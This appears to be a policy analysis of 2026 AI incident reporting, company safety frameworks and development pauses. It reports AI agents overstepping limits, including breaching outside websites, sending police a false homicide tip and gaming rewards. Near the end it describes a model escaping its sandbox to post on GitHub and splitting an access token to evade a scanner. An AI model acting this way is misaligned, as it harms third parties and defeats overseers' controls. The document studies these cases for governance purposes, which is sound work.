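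On July 18, a Claude model testing interactions with randomly selected websites sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched a description. A spam filter caught the tip before investigators saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable.

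Anthropic publicly disclosed both episodes on October 9. It told the White House and each agency involved about them, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* on the Greek news site Reporter.gr, and said it would report further cases as it found them.

These incidents involved no injury, no serious damage and no apparent deception of Anthropic, so they fell well outside SB 53 and probably outside the European definitions too. Yet they drew the firmest White House response of all the cases.

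### Where the delays came from

The table gives the main dates. Where a source gives only a month, the delay is a range.

| | Event | Company identifies it | Affected party learns | Public learns | Event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20; irregular activity seen in May | By July 16, on its own | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI | At most 5 days, without OpenAI's help |
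| Medicare portal | June | By September | September | By October | 84 days |
| Three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27, for the two that Anthropic reached | July 30 | 88 to 117 days for the earliest |
| Visa applications | May to August | Late September | By October 9 | October 9 | Over 4 months for the earliest |
| Police tip | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | October 9 | 81 days |

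In Anthropic's cases, most of the delay came before the company discovered the incidents. It took 72 days to discover the false tip and nine more to tell the police. California's agencies now propose a 48-hour deadline. If that deadline had applied from discovery, the police would have been told only a week earlier. The April breach went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic then took three days to notify the victims.

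Shorter deadlines will therefore not help much unless companies also have to look for incidents. The public dates for the Medicare breach do not show how much of OpenAI's 84 days passed before it found the intrusion, so it is unclear how far the delay reflects a failure of monitoring rather than a failure to report.

Anthropic's discovery date is disputed. Members of Congress asked the company whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unusual activity before July 23. In a follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office, they complained that Anthropic's reply had not addressed the question.

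### What the companies had promised

The companies had made general promises about openness before 2026, but these set no deadline for telling a victim about an incident. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and five other companies told the White House that they would work towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their safety frameworks, except for information that was risky to release or commercially sensitive.

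Neither promise amounts to incident reporting. Slides from a government workshop in May, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuing exchange of safety knowledge from formal notice to an authority about a particular event. A company could keep the 2023 promise by discussing dangerous capabilities in general, without telling Australia about its website.

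Anthropic made a more specific promise after its incidents, saying it would regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. These criteria would let outsiders check whether it had left something out. Anthropic also gave METR wider access than OpenAI had allowed, covering transcripts beyond the period of the incidents and interviews in which staff may share confidential information.

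Companies voluntarily disclosed a good deal in 2026. OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's breaches, and Anthropic corrected an explanation that had favoured it. But outsiders reported other cases. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions by a Claude model in the institute's own tests, and Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. A Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar counts about 30 incidents that four companies disclosed between July and October, and estimates from his own tally that the true number is over 80. He works for a security vendor and the larger figure is rough, but no official count exists to compare it with.

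### How aviation collects reports of near misses

Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport outside Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could fly after air traffic control cleared them to approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

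The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975 and offered its users some protection from punishment. Pilots and air traffic controllers distrusted it because the FAA also enforces the rules and can suspend a pilot's licence. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power over pilots, to collect and analyse the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976.

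A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA's analysts may call for more detail. They then remove identifying information, send back the part of the form with the person's name as a dated receipt, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If the account reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. FAA rules bar the agency from using the report itself to punish the person who sent it, except when it involves an accident or crime.

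The immunity is limited. If the FAA learns about a violation some other way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it, and meets several other conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved an accident or a crime or shown that the pilot was unqualified. The pilot must also have had no other violation in the previous five years. A report does not prevent passengers from suing.

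These reports cannot show how often something happens. If reports of planes entering a runway without permission doubled, there might have been more such events, or pilots might have become more willing to report them. Immunity also skews the sample towards rule violations that pilots think the FAA may discover. NASA warns that the number of reports is only a lower bound on the number of events. The reports are useful for finding out what can go wrong and why, as with the ambiguous instructions at Dulles.

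AI companies could improve on aviation's incident reporting because they can record everything an agent does. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, a figure that could not be calculated from pilots' voluntary recollections. This rate is unreliable because the search that found these incidents missed a fourth, but regulators could require companies to report how many runs they checked, how they checked them, and what they found.

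### From aviation to AI

GovAI recommends that AI reporting laws be changed in seven ways:

- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to their source;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- encourage early, candid reports by trying out safe harbours, meaning limited protection for those who report;
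- require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The four cases support most of this list. All began in training or testing, so a law limited to released products would have missed them. Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it several days before OpenAI recognised its own agents, which is why attribution matters. GovAI also criticises the EU for requiring neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers after a company notifies the authorities. Independent investigation seems especially valuable because OpenAI kept some questions out of METR's inquiry. But nothing on the list directly requires developers to search for incidents, and slow detection caused most of the delay in Anthropic's cases.

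The US government adopted parts of this approach on October 16, when NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. The practices use the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives their definitions. An "SI control incident" happens when one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or its means of human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

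Neither definition requires anyone outside the company to suffer harm. This is a change from May, when Raunak and Cihon (2026), in the NIST presentation *AI Incident Management*, proposed a category for the misuse or malfunction of AI, but their working definition covered only cases that caused harm.

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches clearly count as control incidents, and the visa applications almost certainly do. The police tip is harder to classify because, according to Reporter.gr, Anthropic had told Claude not to log in to accounts, enter personal data or submit anything that could be destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A ban on lying to the police is surely implicit, so the dispute would be over whether a message that ended up in a spam folder was "significant". The capture-the-flag cases are difficult for a different reason. Anthropic had instructed Claude to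 attack something and set no limits on where it could look, but it had not told Claude to attack real companies, and the reference to implicit limits probably covers such attacks.

Anthropic has also described what look like near misses. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that models in internal tests exploited various mistakes the company had made in setting up their sandboxes, though none of these led to a breach of outside systems. The company did not say how many there were. The practices would have a company share such events and explain what the agents did and why.

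The reporting practices call on companies to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach its target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. The practices ask companies to make any legally required reports first, then voluntarily send information on incidents and near misses to centres at NIST and the NSA. Companies should also share details publicly, where appropriate, as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Other practices ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and preserve model weights and test environments for investigators, which matches GovAI's recommendation on data.

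The definitions have gaps. If a hacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the practices treat the agent as instructed, so the event is not a control incident. This separates an agent's own misbehaviour from an ordinary attack, but investigators may find it hard to tell the two apart early on. The Mitiga executive also objects that the document is mainly for the laboratories and offers little to the organisations their agents hit. NIST is planning further guidance on agents and on reporting, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

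### Liability, trade secrets and too many reports

Companies have good reason to fear that a candid report will be used against them. Hoefer notes that a report of what failed, and when engineers knew, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The October practices could add to this worry, since the National Law Review article predicts that courts and insurers will treat them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. New York's penalties may also discourage reporting. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file.

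Aviation's immunity for voluntary reports is a partial model for AI. It reduces the regulator's penalty but leaves victims free to sue, and it doesn't cover accidents. A similar rule could protect a company that promptly reports a near miss, but not in cases of harm, recklessness or concealment. The public would lose little, because officials would seldom have learned about the near miss otherwise.

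NASA's scheme protects individual pilots, but an AI company is more like an airline. The closer precedent is the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme for companies. The FAA forgoes a fine if an airline reports its own inadvertent violation before the agency finds out, stops it immediately and agrees to a lasting fix. AI regulators could copy those conditions. They could also run a confidential channel for individual engineers, who may notice a near miss that their managers would rather ignore.

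The anonymity NASA gives pilots is harder to copy because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, and anyone in the industry could probably identify the company from a detailed report. Legal limits on how officials may use reports are therefore more important than removing names.

The objection about trade secrets is weaker for reports to government than for publication. An official can learn which control failed without seeing the model's weights or training methods, and state laws already keep incident reports out of public records. Nuclear operators exchange confidential reports through an industry body. Deciding what to tell competitors is harder, because they need enough technical detail to check for the same flaw. Anthropic's handling of its July incidents suggests a compromise. It promised a lightly redacted transcript of one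 incident and withheld the others for the time being to protect the organisations that Claude had breached.

Officials could also receive more reports than they can review. The first-stage software in Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which would have been useless to a state emergency office, but the search ended with four serious incidents. Companies can do most of the filtering if the law sets a clear severity test and officials can audit how companies apply it. Companies could then report near misses in a short monthly summary and send immediate reports only for incidents that reach outsiders or defeat a major safeguard.

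A large number of reports would also be hard to use if each company described events in its own way. Matias and Zhang point out that there are no standards yet for reporting or analysing AI incidents. They add that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead investigators, a problem aviation never had with aircraft. Reports should therefore rely on logs the agent could not alter rather than on its own account of what it was doing.

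### The White House demands immediate disclosure

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on October 4 to coordinate federal policy on AI. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip, the task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" and warned it would not tolerate late reports, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The statement specified no penalties.

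The demand appears to have no general legal basis. The task force coordinates policy and makes recommendations, and its statements cannot create a duty that Congress has not enacted. Existing cybersecurity or securities rules might require disclosure in particular cases. Officials could also pressure companies through government contracts or existing enforcement powers, so ignoring the demand might still have consequences.

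The administration's later remarks support this reading. On October 12 the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said developers must notify the government when problems arise, and pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, MeriTalk reported. He also wanted the government to be able to verify companies' claims itself. Five days later the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk (2026). The task force would not need to consider this if a general duty to report already existed. Clayton said the approach builds on the voluntary White House accord that AI companies signed in September.

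By mid-October the task force had put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials. The October 16 practices cover a narrower set of events and remain voluntary. The task force has until February 1, 2027, 120 days from its creation, to make its recommendations.

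## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Companies wrote capability thresholds so they could act before there was any incident to report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish such thresholds. Crossing one usually requires the company to add safeguards and rarely requires it to stop. In the few cases that call for a halt, the company's own executives judge whether the conditions are met.

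### From a threat to a halt

A model crossed OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* quotes the threat scenario behind that threshold, in which someone acting alone could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

Companies have discretion even over which dangers their frameworks cover. A danger left off a company's list cannot trigger any response under its framework, however well a model scores. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025 and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service and monitoring of how people use its models. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful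 manipulation five months later. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for hacking.

Next, the company describes an ability that would make the scenario possible. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI gives no number for "many" or "hardened", so it is unclear whether a model that broke into three well-defended systems would count.

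Testers can't safely check this on real power stations, so they use substitutes such as practice networks with planted flaws. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicator thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached the level, and experts then investigate further. The scores depend on how hard testers try to get the best out of a model. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for doing this, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating a model was low.

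The cut-off also needs a safety margin, since the next model might otherwise pass the dangerous level between tests. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). The company removed the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature for such precise predictions. That was probably true, but it left the size of the margin to judgement.

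People have to interpret test results to decide whether a model meets a threshold. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. It based this on several days of tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded from further evidence that the model met the Critical threshold.

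Those 25 days matter because the two findings set different burdens of proof. A rule that stops work when a company can't rule out a danger takes effect sooner than one that stops work only after the company confirms it. OpenAI's threshold describes an ability but doesn't specify how sure the company must be that a model has it.

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

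A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" capability level needs stronger security, safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI uses it widely internally. If a model reaches the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

But the 2025 framework did not define that standard, so OpenAI would write the condition for resuming work after its model had met the condition for stopping. Something similar happened in August 2026, when the company said it was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Some work on Astra was on hold at the time.

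### What the three companies have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, commits the company to delaying development in only two situations. Both require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

In one case, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the other case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument about its own model. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

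This leaves out what is probably the most likely case, a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards or won't disclose what safeguards it has. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases but does not promise one.

A model that could help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons doesn't trigger a delay either. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections for such models, including controls against theft and filters that block dangerous requests. Williams and Freund point out in their GovAI analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that it is unclear whether the company would pause if it could not keep even these promises.

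Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. This requirement limits their discretion in the situation where they are probably most tempted to excuse a risk.

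Google DeepMind organises its framework around "critical capability levels". Under the versions it published in 2025, a model that reached one of these levels needed a safety case before release, and "the appropriate corporate governance function", as the February text called it, had to find that case adequate. In September 2025, DeepMind extended the requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

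In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added a governance section. An independent review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the update as an improvement overall, partly because of a stricter security standard. But it calls the governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

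| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What calls for a halt | A model that crosses the AI research threshold, if Anthropic is well ahead or all close competitors have strong safeguards: "delay AI development and deployment as needed" | A model at the Critical level: "halt further development" | A model at a critical level waits for a safety review before release (2025 versions) |
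| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in some cases | Chief executive or designate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse | An internal governance body (2025 versions) |
| What lets work resume | A strong argument that the company has contained the risk, parity with competitors, or loss of its lead | OpenAI specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | The body accepts the safety case (2025 versions) |

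All three texts predate the events of August and September. Anthropic and DeepMind do not appear to have issued newer versions, and OpenAI does not appear to have finished its rewrite by the end of November.

OpenAI published separate safeguards on November 18, covering research, internal use and release. Training now takes place in environments without internet access, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The company also built a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The internet-access trigger is much clearer than the Critical threshold, because software can check whether a model has made an outside connection. It addresses the failed automatic stop of September 20, but it would not stop a model that became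 dangerously capable while staying inside its sandbox.

Outside reviewers had already complained about vagueness. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, called the framework's current version clearly better than its predecessor but "underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". It found the proposed misalignment safeguards concerning and objected that the safeguards sections generally don't state how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found similar components in twelve companies' policies, including capability thresholds, though it covers earlier versions of Anthropic's and DeepMind's policies. Companies can therefore adopt similar frameworks while leaving the most important terms unspecified.

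Companies also keep separate documents for legal compliance, which can cover different risks. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, which is not a tracked category in its Preparedness Framework.

### Measuring a twofold or fivefold speed-up

The AI research threshold matters more than the others because models that help build better models could cross every other threshold before anyone has prepared safeguards. It is also one of the few thresholds that the companies express in numbers, so it is a good test of how precise a trigger can be.

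Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a much larger acceleration. To meet the acceleration test, a model must cause a generational improvement in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3 compressed to four weeks, which implies a normal pace of about 20 weeks.

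"Double the rate of progress" here means two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, a ninefold "effective scaleup". These gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years give 9 × 9, or 81-fold, and Anthropic would have to see that 81-fold scaleup in one year. A fivefold speed-up on the same baseline would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year.

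Anthropic must therefore estimate how fast AI is progressing now and how fast it would normally progress. To meet the threshold, the current rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, not extra staff or computing power, accounts for much of the change, and the trend has to look likely to accelerate further.

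Small errors in these estimates could delay the trigger considerably. Suppose the true rate has doubled to 81-fold a year, and Anthropic's estimate of the total scaleup could be off by a factor of two in either direction. After three months, the true scaleup would be threefold, but Anthropic could measure anything from 1.5-fold to sixfold. Normal progress over three months is about 1.7-fold. The measured rate could therefore be anywhere from three-quarters of the normal rate to 3.3 times it, so the company could hardly tell whether progress had sped up.

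After a full year, the same error would give a narrower and much more useful range of 1.7 to 2.3 times the normal rate. But Anthropic would have made two years of progress while waiting, and the result could still fall below the threshold.

The baseline can also be wrong. If Anthropic believed that normal progress was 12-fold a year when it was really ninefold, an 81-fold year would look like a speed-up of about 1.8 instead of 2. This error is easy to make because AI tools may already have contributed to progress in the years the company treats as normal.

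OpenAI's version has a built-in delay. If "several months" means three, and each model generation takes four weeks, about three generations would arrive before the acceleration counted as sustained. The alternative test, a superhuman research agent, could trigger earlier, but someone would have to decide what counts as superhuman.

Anthropic clarified in July that its threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have been dramatically slower. The company reasons that progress in that case might continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement.

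The distinction became important in November, when METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. How close Anthropic was to the threshold for its only promise of a delay depends on which comparison METR made. If METR was comparing with earlier years, Anthropic was close, but if it was comparing with the progress Anthropic would have made without AI, the company could be much further away.

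On November 30 Anthropic adopted a rule that requires no estimate of how fast AI is progressing. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. An outsider with access to its records could check whether it had waited. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time.

A 14-day wait looks too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration by itself. By OpenAI's figures, if a generation that normally took 20 weeks took only four, a 14-day wait would stretch it to six weeks, still more than three times the normal pace. A 60-day wait would reduce the pace to about 1.6 times normal, and a 90-day wait to about 1.2 times. These rough estimates assume that work stops completely during the wait, but researchers could continue with older models, so the wait would slow progress less than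 this.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

A company can also relax its safeguards without breaking its promises if its framework allows this when a competitor lacks similar safeguards. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if another laboratory had already released a similar one.

OpenAI sets conditions for relaxing its own requirements in response to a competitor. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The public acknowledgement is valuable because it would alert governments and other companies. The condition on safeguards is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could meet it with weak safeguards if the competitor had almost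 none.

In the 2025 versions of its framework, DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic broadened its clause over time. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to argue to the US government for regulation.

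The argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if other companies' models already pose the same danger. This is fairly convincing for misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will use whichever model provides it, so blocking the request on one model may not prevent much if another allows it. The argument is less convincing for loss of control, because every additional model that might escape or sabotage its developer's work adds risk, even if competitors' models are already unsafe. A clause that treats the two dangers alike therefore permits more than the argument supports.

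### How Anthropic revised its promise to pause

A company can also weaken a promise by rewriting it. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year. Some changes strengthened it. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews of the company's risk assessments. But version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed the policy's best-known promise.

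Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. The policy's terms were more flexible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 said that if the company could not put required safeguards in place immediately, it would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. The clause on competitors provided another exception. Still, many readers understood the promise as unconditional, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

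In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises more modest safeguards than before and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it is clearly ahead. Previously, it promised strong safeguards but could lower them if competitors did not match them. Version 3.0 also changes protection against theft by the most capable governments from an eventual requirement to a recommendation for the whole industry.

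Anthropic's main reason for changing the policy was a collective action problem. If it paused while others carried on, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also concluded that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause.

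Anthropic's announcement two weeks earlier, on February 10, makes that second reason more believable. The company reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and the duty to publish a case explaining how the company had dealt with the risks beyond it. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which partly overlapped with this duty, but the company removed the requirement just as it was becoming likely to apply.

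Williams and Freund had mixed views of the change. They feared that Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world, and that a report in which the company admits to high risk but defends deployment won't have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own frameworks without adopting Anthropic's new transparency measures. These include a risk report every three to six months that covers some models Anthropic uses only internally.

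Their overall view nevertheless became more positive as they studied the policy, particularly because the risk reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. Losing the promise to pause worried them less than it worried others, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They said the update's overall benefit depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise that the company will not follow. That is a reasonable defence of admitting the problem, but not of every change that came with it. Anthropic could have made other firm promises instead, and Williams and Freund suggest minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for especially capable models.

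They also thought that a company so worried about collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legislation covering testing and auditing, speed limits on self-improvement and controls on the overall pace of AI. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

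Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy is still a weakness. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public might not learn that a safeguard is being removed until the change takes effect. A notice period of even a month or two for changes that weaken the policy would let employees and officials object before they take effect, and Anthropic could still strengthen the policy immediately.

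### Coordinated pausing, an early proposal for a shared trigger

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way around the collective action problem in 2023, in a GovAI paper called *Coordinated Pausing*. Their idea was that a dangerous test result at one company should stop related work at all of them. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
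2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the result and pause related work too.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

The paper describes four versions, which differ in what makes companies comply. Pausing could be voluntary, backed only by public pressure. Developers could sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions. They could all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pause.

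Coordinated pausing would give a developer less reason to explain away a dangerous result, because its competitors would stop too. Under a company's own framework, a developer that declares such a result may lose ground while its competitors continue. Anthropic also acknowledges in its current policy that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether its conditions for delay apply. Developers would help with this problem by notifying each other of dangerous results.

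But a false alarm would be much more disruptive, since one faulty test could stop work across the industry. Companies might then insist on a very high threshold or on strong proof, either of which would delay a pause. The developers would also have to agree on what counts as related work. A dangerous result in biology might justify stopping some training runs but not a company's work on speech recognition. Companies outside the scheme could keep working and catch up.

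Alaga and Schuett considered the idea promising but warned of practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law. An agreement among competitors to stop developing products can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. The legally required version would largely avoid this problem because the companies would be obeying a statute, but it would need a legislature willing to write the trigger.

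## The pauses companies made in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026, but separately and without a shared trigger like the one Alaga and Schuett proposed. Most of the pauses were partial, and those with known dates lasted weeks. A capability threshold clearly triggered only one, while incidents triggered most of the others.

### What stopped, and for how long

Nearly everything known about these pauses comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest one in the table below, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the training pause that followed the Hugging Face breach. Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

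| Halt | What stopped | What continued | How long | What set it off | Evidence for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: long-horizon model, disclosed July 20 | Internal use of the model | Not stated | Not stated; limited access returned several weeks before July 20 | Incidents: the model got around restrictions in ways that tests had missed | A replay of earlier failures under new safeguards |
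| OpenAI: pause after the Hugging Face breach | RL training of the latest models meant for release; research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Runs that OpenAI cleared one by one | Two weeks for RL training | Incident | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring; no test results |
| OpenAI: Astra controls, August 7 | Astra work that did not meet new security requirements | Astra work that met them | Open-ended; many runs still on hold on August 18 | Capability threshold: OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level | Each run's move to a more secure environment |
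| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Training of future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | Until August 28 | Mixed: the breach and the Astra finding | New requirements in place |
| OpenAI: September pause | Training and testing of the most capable models, and their use with tools | Attacks by OpenAI's own agents on its defences | 11 days, to October 1 | Incident | Results of those attacks, and repairs |
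| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Not stated | Still on hold on November 18 | Judgement, after poor results in internal tests | None so far |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | Outside and in-house tests of unreleased models | Not stated | In-house tests "briefly"; both running again by August 31 | Incidents | Live monitoring, stronger isolation, commitments from partners |
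| Anthropic: RL environments | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Other RL training | Several weeks; some still on hold on August 31 | Incidents | Live monitoring; manual review of some tasks |

The table probably misses some less visible pauses. Anthropic also described two from earlier in the year in its August 31 post. In February, it discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview because the model had started gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Neither case involved a threshold or an outside victim, and a company could easily treat such decisions as ordinary engineering and never announce them.

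### The evidence for starting again

OpenAI gave the most detail about its long-horizon model, which it had built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and posted them there. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two to keep the scanner from recognising it.

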